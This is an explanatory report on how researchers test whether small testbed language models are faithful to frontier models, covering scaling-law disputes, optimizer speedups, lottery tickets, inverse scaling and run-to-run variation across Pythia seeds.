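# Tests of whether a small model system is faithful to frontier language models

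## What a testbed is, and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A testbed is a model system that researchers study in place of a larger one, the target model, which they cannot afford to train or cannot look inside. For language models, the target is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, and the testbed may be a thousandth of its size. A testbed is also called an intermediate model system, because it falls between frontier models and the very small networks that theorists study on toy tasks, such as adding two numbers. A testbed is faithful when studying it leads to the same answer as studying the target would. But researchers use testbeds when they cannot get that answer from the target, so they need another way to check whether a testbed's results can be trusted.

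### How pretraining works, and why a frontier run happens once

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining starts with random weights and makes trillions of small changes to them (Quanta Magazine, 2025) until the network predicts text well. At each step, a program feeds the network some text from a very large collection, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average of these errors is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The program then works out how each weight contributed to the error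 and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the true next tokens more probable.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, sort the ingredients of a training run into architecture (the layout of the network), data, task (what counts as error) and learning rule (how the weights move, and from what starting values). Hyperparameters are settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Together these make up the training recipe. Whoever runs the training can record every weight at every step, and Simon and colleagues conclude that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Outsiders who study a commercial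 model face both problems, since developers usually keep the data private and often the weights too.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training after pretraining, using a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. It can matter more than the model's size. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI fine-tuned on demonstrations and human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such fine-tuning. A testbed can therefore differ from its target in ways that comparing their sizes would not reveal.

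Pretraining a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train a model at that scale only once, and that most researchers with questions about such models cannot train one at all. This rules out the usual experiments for establishing cause and effect. For example, testing whether a new source of data improves reasoning would require training the model several times with the data and several times without it, then comparing the averages, because results vary by chance between runs. Developers do make such comparisons on smaller models, but these are still expensive. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

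Scientists generally work with models well below the frontier. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers were building, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in scientific use. These figures cover models that scientists used for any purpose, and they don't measure how well a small model can represent a large one.

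### What lies between a toy task and a frontier model

In a toy task, a network of one or two layers learns something like addition on a clock face. The researcher knows the right answer for every input and can sometimes work out the whole algorithm the network has learned. Testbeds are richer than this, and they differ from their targets in various ways.

The most familiar testbed is a small model trained on real text, such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and was trained on web pages, much as its successors were, and a university group can retrain it from scratch. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2's role in experiments on language learning to that of white mice in biology. But GPT-2 differs from a frontier model in size, data and most details of its training recipe, so if the two behave differently,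 nobody can tell which of these differences is the cause.

Using a family of models partly avoids that problem. König and colleagues define a family as models that share central parts of their recipe, and researchers often build one by training the same design at many sizes. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, trained models ranging from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted their curves on the models up to 34 million, checked them on those of 67 to 134 million, and kept the largest for a final test. The smallest took less than an hour to train on one GPU. When a family's recipe is a scaled-down version of the target's, its small members are what König and colleagues call proxy models. A proxy model needs a scaling recipe, which specifies how the learning rate, the architecture and other settings should change with size. In a variant called under-training, the proxy has as many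 parameters as the target but is trained on fewer tokens.

Other researchers simplify the training text but not the network. Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* cites Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs*, a research programme that gives realistic language models controlled tasks. If the training text consists of computer-generated biographies of fictional people, for example, the experimenter knows every fact the model could have learned and how often each one appeared, which nobody knows about a crawl of the web. But such text lacks the messiness of natural text, and some behaviours of large models may depend on it.

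Finally, experimenters can fine-tune a finished model to show the behaviour of interest. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on facts about invented authors and then tests methods for making it forget them. A model deliberately trained to show a chosen behaviour is called a model organism, again by analogy with the laboratory mouse. It can be as large as any model that permits fine-tuning. Its faithfulness is in doubt because of how the behaviour arose, since the experimenter produced in a few hours what would otherwise have developed, if at all, over a whole pretraining run.

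### The case for testbeds and the standard objection

The simplest argument for studying small models is that researchers can make progress on them. In a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with one or two layers, the inputs and outputs have a plain meaning, and there is little between them to complicate the analysis. Work on such models can help in two ways. First, it may reveal circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out one computation, that also occur in larger models. The best-known example is the induction head, which searches the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it now. Interpretability researchers found induction heads in a two-layer model and later in much larger ones. Second, working on small models shows researchers which tools and concepts help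 in analyzing a network, though this benefit is less certain because some techniques that work well on toy models have worked less well on bigger ones.

*Anchor function* (2024), which proposes a set of artificial benchmark functions for studying language models, argues that to understand a complex phenomenon, researchers should be able to reproduce it under controlled conditions, as biologists do with animal models. Simon and colleagues give a reason why this might work for language models. Networks with different seeds, widths and even architectures often come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and more so as the models get larger and better. A precise version of this finding would justify applying conclusions from one model to another, but none exists yet, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

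Liu gives the usual two-part objection that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, and that even if it does, it may work for entirely different reasons. A single experiment on the large model would expose the first problem. The second is harder to detect because the two models behave the same way. For example, if a small and a large model both refuse a request, but the small one reacts to a keyword and the large one to the meaning, then a method that removes the refusal in the small model may do nothing to the large one.

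Liu's answer is to interpolate by building a path of intermediate systems from the toy model to the real one, changing one feature at a time. One of his examples concerns a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that behaved oddly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the oddity with a simple network and points in a plane, but it was unclear whether the cause was the same, and the quantity the student had measured in the toy did not carry over. Liu recommended keeping the full-sized network and shrinking only the data, to ten images, one per class. If the two ends of such a path behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along it, and the feature that changed there is a good candidate for what the toy left out.

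This seems right as advice, and for an image generator on CIFAR-10 a student can run every step from testbed to target. For a frontier language model, the last steps cost as much as the frontier run itself, which nobody can repeat. Interpolation therefore reduces how far researchers must extrapolate from testbed to target, but they still have to extrapolate.

Many papers assume, without testing, that results on a small model carry over to larger ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* argues that because GPT-2's architecture is representative, results on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs". But architecture is only one of the four ingredients that Simon and colleagues list, so the results still need to be tested on those other models.

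A failed transfer does not always mean that the testbed is unfaithful, either. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the bad reputation of very small models to carelessly chosen hyperparameters, to which small models are unusually sensitive. When they drew settings at random, 7.9 percent of their runs with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. An experimenter who tries only a handful of settings at the small size may therefore be comparing a badly trained small model with a well-trained large one.

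### Faithful to a question

Whether a small model is faithful depends on the question it is used to study, so one has to name that question first. Proxy models have an excellent record of predicting pretraining loss. König and colleagues cite the developers of DeepSeek, who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute. The same proxies would be useless for studying an ability that emerges only above a certain size, because they lack it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to size, data and compute, have made prediction routine for loss, and the open challenge is to make it routine for capabilities, biases, robustness and behaviours that bear on safety.

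König and colleagues offer a way of writing the question down. They treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference, in which the aim is to find out what a change to the recipe does to some outcome. Their definition of a treatment effect is:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe and a is the treatment, the change under study, such as adding mathematical texts to the data. The outcome of interest is y, which could be the loss or a benchmark score, so y(a) is the outcome with the treatment and y(∅) is the outcome without it. The vertical bar means "given", so both terms refer to the same recipe. E is the expected value, the average over the variation that remains from run to run. The ideal experiment would train many models with the treatment and many without it. The effect, τ (tau), is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

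If the target recipe gives an average score of 60 on a reasoning test, and 64 with the mathematical texts added, then τ is 4. A small model whose score rises from 20 to 24 has the same τ, although it is far worse at reasoning. König and colleagues call the small model's recipe, ψ′, externally valid for this treatment and outcome if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′).

This report uses its own definition of faithfulness, which is slightly wider than König and colleagues'. A testbed is *faithful for a question* if its effect equals the target's effect, or if a rule fixed beforehand converts one into the other. Requiring equality would be too strict, because many effects change with size in a regular way. For example, under the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a small model's best value is wrong for a larger one. Simon and colleagues describe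 a rule that corrects for this, the maximal update parameterization, which rescales the settings with width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune a narrow model and apply the result to a wide one, provided that both are wide enough.

The rule has to exist before anyone sees the number it is meant to produce, because some multiplier will always turn one nonzero number into another. If the small model had gone from 20 to 22, someone who already knew the target's result could claim that effects double with scale, and the testbed would look perfect.

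Coarser questions require less accuracy. If a developer wants to know which of two data sets to buy, the testbed must get the sign of the difference right, but the size can be off by a factor of three. Other questions fall outside the formula as König and colleagues state it. A researcher may change a finished model instead of its training recipe, for example by altering its internal activity while it writes. The same subtraction still works if *a* stands for a change made after training. A question about mechanism, such as how a model does addition, involves no treatment. For such a question, the testbed is faithful if the description of its internal computation is also true of the target.

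### Four kinds of validity

An experiment on a testbed can go wrong before anyone asks whether its results transfer to frontier models. König and colleagues distinguish four types of validity, a division they borrow from the social sciences.

Statistical validity concerns noise: does the estimate from a limited number of runs reflect the true value? *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a model with 135 million parameters trained on a single GPU, is candid on the point. Each training stage ran only once, so there is no way to separate the effect of a change from the luck of the run. (The study lists this under internal validity; in König and colleagues' scheme it belongs here.)

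Internal validity is whether a study correctly identifies what caused an effect. Models with a newer architecture tend to score better, but they also tend to have newer training data, so the architecture may contribute nothing to the improvement. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

A real effect in one recipe has external validity if it also holds in the recipe one cares about. *L20-Edu-135M* reports that a form of reinforcement learning that rewards program-checkable answers failed on its model, but adds that the failure might not extend to other reward designs or even to other models of the same size. Generalizing from 135 million parameters to a frontier model is a much larger step than either of these.

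An experiment has construct validity if it still measures the thing in the research question. König and colleagues use privacy as an example. To find out how readily a model leaks its training data, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private documents, going over them several times, and then try to extract them. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document only once and early examples tend to fade, whereas repetition increases leakage. The fine-tuning experiment therefore measures a real effect but overstates the risk for pretraining data. The same doubt applies to any testbed whose makers used fine-tuning to produce the behaviour.

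Proxy models do fairly well under this scheme. Controlled experiments on them have internal validity, and one can train enough of them to overcome the noise. They also keep the original treatment and outcome, which protects construct validity. The only risk is to external validity. König and colleagues' most important point is that experiments on proxy models alone cannot show that the results carry over, which requires further experiments at a larger scale. Even if ten small models fall on a smooth curve, it is an extra assumption that the curve continues. They remark that people who say there is a "scaling law" are usually making that assumption. It sometimes fails for reasons other than size. Several groups have reported that scaling laws for model and data size hold only as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same.

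König and colleagues allow for indirect support. A theory may explain why an effect should persist in larger models, and a literature can gradually record which kinds of result have done so. Both still depend on someone having studied large models at some point.

### The four tests

Researchers have proposed four ways of checking a testbed against a larger model. The scaling-curve test checks whether the losses of both models lie on one fitted curve that relates loss to size, data or compute. The mechanism test compares the models' internal computations to see whether the same features (directions or patterns in a model's activity that stand for something in the input) and the same circuits perform the same functions in both. The intervention test makes the same change to both models, or to both training recipes, and measures whether the outcome moves by the same amount or by the amount that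 a prior rule implies. In the prediction test, researchers use the testbed to forecast what the larger model will do, publish the forecast and the method before the larger run has finished, and then compare the forecast with the result.

Some of these tests measure faithfulness more directly than others. A shared scaling curve is evidence about loss, so someone who wants to know about deception or reasoning must separately show that loss is a valid substitute for them. Evidence of shared mechanisms addresses Liu's worry that a small model could give the right result for the wrong reason. Publishing a forecast ensures that the conversion rule is fixed before the large model's result is known. Only the intervention test measures τ in both the small and the large model, and for changes to the training recipe that means training the larger model at least twice. Nobody can do that at the frontier,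 so this version of the test has to use a "large" model that is still cheap enough to train again.

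## Findings from small networks that did not hold at larger scale

Findings from small networks sometimes disappear when researchers retest them on larger ones, for reasons that differ from case to case. The original experimenters may have tuned their small models poorly, so that the finding was never true of well-tuned small models. The effect may be real but shrink, grow or change sign with size. The small and large runs may differ in data, learning rate or length of training, and these differences may matter more than size. Or the small model may be too weak to show the behaviour.

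These causes call for different remedies. A researcher can retune a badly tuned model, or rerun a small experiment under the large model's training conditions. If the effect itself changes with model size, the researcher needs a rule for converting small-model results to the larger scale. If the small model is too weak, only a bigger one will help. In several of the cases below, people agree that a finding failed to hold but disagree about the cause.

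### Poor tuning: how to divide compute between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If the best model size grows as a power of compute, N ∝ C^a, then the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a), so the exponent a determines how to divide additional compute between model size and text.

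In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, using models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. On that estimate, a developer with a hundred times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times more text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, using models with between 44 million and 16 billion parameters, estimated the exponent at 0.50, which means that the same increase in compute should make the model and the data each ten times larger. They trained Chinchilla on this principle, and it outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute.

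Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, identified what had gone wrong by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' result and then correcting it one change at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. Kaplan and colleagues had found a raw exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size (the amount of text used for each weight update). Porian and colleagues aimed to reproduce the raw figure.

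| Procedure | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' original | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning batch size and optimizer settings by model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

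The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates a large model's compute by about 10 percent and a very small model's by about 90 percent. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. For the small models, this was at least as long as the best complete training run, so they had to train on more text than they needed. The batches of half a million tokens were also too big for the small models, which finished their ideal runs after a few hundred updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the decay of the learning rate, but correcting for that moved the exponent by only about 0.03.

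All of these errors were worst at the smallest scales, so they changed the slope of the fitted line. The resulting error grows the further the line is extended.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the gap by bookkeeping alone. They started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their losses:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

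Here E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become, and the other constants come from the fit. Substituting C/(6N) for D and minimizing the loss over N gives the exponent a = β/(α + β), which is 0.51 with one published set of constants and 0.46 with another. But Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the table that gives each token its starting vector. This table is a negligible share of a large model but half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song recalculated Hoffmann and colleagues' curves without the embeddings, over Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when the embeddings were left out.

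The two explanations overlap but differ. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the problem with warmup, and so recovered the corrected 0.73 but not the raw 0.88. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues revisited the dispute and found that how they counted parameters made little difference to their own small-scale laws, and that tuning mattered far more. However, they were judging how well a curve predicts loss, and a curve can predict loss well while giving a poor estimate of the exponent *a*.

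Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent is the one that has held up, though it is less universal than people sometimes assume. DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.518 on the same dataset, suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

Of the four tests, the scaling-curve test might well have missed the mistake in 2020. Porian and colleagues noticed that two of the errors nearly cancelled, because poor settings made the small models' losses too high while leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute look too low. As a result, the curve of best loss against compute looked almost the same before and after all the corrections. Only the fully tuned version extrapolated well, however, so a strict test that held back the largest runs could have caught the mistake. The intervention test would have caught it, and in effect did when Hoffmann and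 colleagues changed the allocation at a large budget and got a better model.

### Effects that change with size: faster optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error, into an update. The standard optimizer is AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately. Newer ones such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo work on a whole matrix of weights at once. Their inventors have often reported, mostly from small models, that they reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. A speedup of that size would save a great deal on a frontier run, so the claim is a natural one to check at larger scale.

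Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. To measure an alternative's speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data, used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the alternative's loss, and divided that by the amount the alternative had used.

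Much of the speedup claimed for newer optimizers came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW baselines. In a recipe for 100-million-parameter models that many earlier papers had copied from GPT-3, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer achieved more than a 1.4× speedup, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup no longer led to better benchmark results. After the longest runs, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 and the Muon model 66.98. Wen and colleagues extended their fitted curves and predicted that at 7 billion parameters, with the amount of data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

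Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such decline with size in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They measured a steady speed-up of about 1.4× for Muon, Soap and Shampoo over nearly the same range, 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model only. For the larger models, they scaled the learning rate by the maximal update parameterization and reduced the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to width. When they kept both settings constant instead, the speed-up quickly vanished.

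One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that small tuning errors cause large errors in the measured speed-up. Loss falls very slowly with compute, roughly as C^(−0.05), so a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of 2/0.05 = 40 percent in compute. If Muon's learning rate is slightly wrong at the larger size and this raises loss by 2 percent, most of a 1.4× advantage disappears.

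It is hard to say which group is right. Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimizers at the larger sizes by halving and doubling the settings, so poor tuning of the large models could plausibly explain the earlier decline. But their standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Wen and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter models at up to eight times that ratio. Neither group tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

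A much smaller experiment shows how tuning can reverse an apparent trend with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) studied a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as training proceeds, on models that use 1.9 to 15 million parameters for each token. With shared settings, the variant's advantage over ordinary Muon shrank as the models grew, from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a unit of loss). Tuning both methods removed about 90 percent of the advantage at the smallest size, but the remainder grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051. This growth was measured at three sizes, two of them with a single seed, so it is only suggestive.

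*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. So Muon works at very large scale, but measuring its speed-up over AdamW at that scale would require training the same model with both optimizers.

A speed-up is a treatment effect, so the intervention test is the right one for this claim, and it must include fresh tuning at each model size. Fitting a scaling curve to each optimizer is not enough, because even when both curves are smooth, a slight error in either slope changes the gap between them. Wen and colleagues' forecast for 7 billion parameters could also serve as a prediction test if someone trained the two models at that size.

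### A different training regime: lottery tickets

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, often more than 90 percent of them, with little loss of accuracy, but the pruned network is usually hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again, repeating the cycle to prune further. The resulting small networks often learned as well as the original. They called these networks winning tickets and proposed that every large, randomly initialized network contains one.

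The main example in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" was Lenet, a network of 266,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Pruned to 21 percent of its weights, with those weights reset to their original starting values, it reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. The paper calls such a pruned network a winning ticket. When the same pruned network started from new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket and ended half a percentage point less accurate, so the pattern of connections alone could not account for the result. Convolutional networks of up to 4.3 million parameters also contained winning tickets, but finding them in deeper networks already required a learning-rate warmup.

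Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, examined that weakness in two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without the warmup, resetting to the initial weights gave no benefit. Resnet-18, pruned to about 17 percent of its weights, reached 87.7 percent accuracy, the same as a randomly pruned network and below the full network's 90.5 percent. They then tried rewinding the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training. The pruned networks beat the originals when rewound to step 500 of 30,000 for Resnet-18, or step 100 of 112,000 for VGG-19. Rewinding also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A Resnet-50 with 70 percent of its weights removed lost no accuracy there when rewound to a point 4.4 percent of the way through training.

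Whether resetting worked depended on the training regime, although people often attribute the failure to network size. Resetting failed on a Resnet-18 with 274,000 parameters, hardly more than Lenet, but worked on the same network when the experimenters lowered the learning rate or added warmup. They also trained copies of a pruned network on the same data in different orders and compared the final weights. Copies of a winning ticket ended up much closer together than copies of a randomly pruned network. Where resetting failed, the copies were no closer than random ones, but they became closer once the experimenters rewound to a later step. This suggests that a pruned network's training is easily disrupted in its first few hundred steps, especially at a high learning rate.

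Frankle and colleagues restated the lottery ticket hypothesis to allow for rewinding, and the original version now holds only under less demanding conditions. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) gives the same account of why rewinding works and notes that others have extended the idea to BERT, an early language model. The revision gives up part of the hypothesis's original appeal, which was the possibility that a small trainable network exists before any training.

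The researchers caught this failure with an intervention test, applying the same procedure to both kinds of network and comparing the outcomes. The other tests would have been less useful. The mechanism test compares what trained networks compute, but this problem arose during training. A scaling curve fitted to the full networks' losses would have contained no information about pruning.

### Other changes of regime: fine-tuning, code and architecture

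In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning and found that AdamW overtakes Muon once the pretraining data is large enough. In larger models this happens at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters, so the reversal involves both a change of regime and a true change with size. A short experiment that stops at the pretraining loss would favour Muon, but a developer who cares about the fine-tuned model could reach the opposite conclusion. Only an intervention test that includes fine-tuning would reveal either change.

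Whether an optimizer's advantage holds at larger scale can also depend on whether training is measured in steps or in elapsed time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which covers diffusion models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, not language models, reports that Muon kept its per-step advantage over AdamW at every size. However, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time because each Muon step takes longer.

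Changes to the architecture have a poor record as well. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) rebuilt many published improvements to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful gain. Those that did help were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The study mainly varied the code and the tasks rather than the size of the model, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that small-scale results don't hold at larger scale. It suggests that a published improvement can depend on unreported details of the original implementation. If a change doesn't transfer between codebases, its failure at larger scale is weak evidence that scale was the cause.

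Some architectural findings depend on model size. For example, the preference for one placement of the normalization layers over another becomes clearer as models grow. To catch a change that does not transfer, an experimenter has to run the intervention test in a scaled-down copy of the target's own recipe, rather than rely on a gain over someone else's baseline.

### Small models too weak to show the behaviour

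König and colleagues note that small proxy models are no use for studying abilities that emerge only at larger sizes. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own work, because most of the abilities people value in language models do not appear at the sizes they trained. Their conclusions therefore concern only loss.

A clear trend in small models that reverses at larger scale is a worse problem than an absent behaviour, which is at least easy to notice. McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues tested still larger models and found that performance recovered on some of these tasks, making the full curve U-shaped.

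Suppose the task is to write a well-known proverb with a different last word. A very small model has learned neither the proverb nor how to follow the instruction, so its answer is close to random. A medium-sized model has learned the proverb and completes it in the usual way, which is wrong. A large model has also learned to follow the instruction. Someone extrapolating from the first two models would predict that the large one almost always fails. The claim that such tasks get harder with scale was therefore true only for the range of model sizes that people had tested.

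The scoring method can cause part of the difficulty. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 will get a whole ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.9 per token, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. A score that accepts only perfect answers makes this look like a sudden new ability, although the per-token probability may have risen steadily through the small models. According to Lourie and colleagues, better metrics remove some of this irregularity but not all.

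The scaling-curve test on pretraining loss would have missed a U-shaped task, because loss can fall smoothly as models grow while the score on one task falls and then rises. A prediction test would have revealed the error once the larger model existed. Only the mechanism test might have revealed the problem beforehand, by showing that the medium-sized models relied on a memorized phrase, but it could not have shown at what size a better method would take over.

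### A small-scale result that did transfer

The dispute over compute also includes a successful extrapolation from small models. After making their corrections, Porian and colleagues extended their fitted line to Chinchilla's compute budget, about 23,000 times the largest budget in the fit, and got a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size. They also trained a 901-million-parameter model at a budget beyond the fitted range, using the settings their rules prescribed, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

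The first of these results is less independent than it looks. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen Chinchilla's size using their own scaling law, so the result shows agreement between two scaling laws, and Porian and colleagues knew the answer in advance. Even so, models of the same small sizes gave the wrong exponent under one procedure and the accepted one under another, so the original error came from the procedure rather than the size of the models.

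Qiu and colleagues had a more modest success of the same kind. They fixed their rules for scaling the settings before applying them to the larger models, and the halving and doubling checks confirmed that the resulting values were close to the best. They warn that the learning rate may need further correction if the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

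The cases in this section cannot be used to estimate what share of small-scale findings fail at larger scale. They are here because somebody thought the original claim important enough to retest and the result interesting enough to publish. A company that tries a published trick on a large model and sees no benefit has little reason to announce it, and if the trick works, the company may prefer to keep that secret. Most findings from small models are never tested at larger scale.

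The optimizer study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to providing a proper denominator for a failure rate, because they chose their ten alternatives before they knew the results. None of the ten reached the 2× speed-up that papers in this field commonly claim. But Wen and colleagues picked optimizers that were widely used, recent or representative of a type, and a rate for optimizers would not apply to findings about data or deception. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39 percent of benchmark tasks scaled reliably, but that is a share of tasks, not of the claims researchers make from small models.

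Any failure rate would also depend on what counts as a failure. If an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up achieves only 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, the claimed figure is wrong, but the optimizer is still the faster one. That result would satisfy a developer choosing between two optimizers, but a developer who had budgeted for the claimed saving would run out of compute about halfway through training.

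## How much two runs of the same recipe differ

Training the target model a second time with a new seed would produce a slightly different model that answered some questions differently. Every test of a testbed should use this difference as a baseline, because it is unreasonable to expect a small model to match the target more closely than a second run of the target would. Suppose a testbed and its target give different answers to 12 percent of the questions on a test. If two runs of the target differ on 10 percent, the testbed matches the target nearly as well as a second run would, but if two runs never differ, the whole 12 percent counts against the testbed.

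Even small models are often trained only once. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for studying how training works, reports that each model was trained once because using 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars. Early findings about a Pythia model therefore came from a single run and might not hold for another run of the same recipe.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Two years later, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) supplied some of the missing runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), bringing the total to ten runs per size, including the originals. Every run used the same code, hyperparameters and collection of English text, and only the seed changed. They released 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from each run.

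Average scores hardly depended on the seed. On the tests that these models could do better than chance, runs of the same size scored about the same, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs by Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

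Agreement between seeds, measured by κ, settled at about 0.5 after some 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. On a test with four options, where two models guessing at random agree a quarter of the time, a κ of 0.5 means that they choose the same option on 62.5 percent of the questions. A testbed that disagrees with its target on a third of such questions may therefore match it no worse than a second run of the target's recipe would. κ was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this was because the barely trained models were all picking the same wrong default answer.

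Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' scores over the course of training correlated at 0.99 between model sizes, and they conclude that small models are a reliable guide to larger ones in this respect. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the score curves begin to rise around step 1,000, climb steeply until step 10,000 and then flatten. Any two curves of that shape correlate strongly even if they end at different heights, as these did, with larger models scoring better.

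The two exceptions at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. To see when they went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average magnitude and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a run's checkpoints into a few states. Healthy runs passed through five states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state. These deviations began long before their test scores suffered. But the states are not much use as an early warning, because predicting a run's final score from them required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

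Two of the ten models with 410 million parameters, the largest size, went wrong, and none of the forty smaller ones did. The other eight also varied more in when they left the first state, with a standard deviation of about 22,600 steps, compared with 700 or less at every smaller size. Because only one size was affected, it is unclear whether training becomes less predictable as models grow or whether this recipe suits that size badly.

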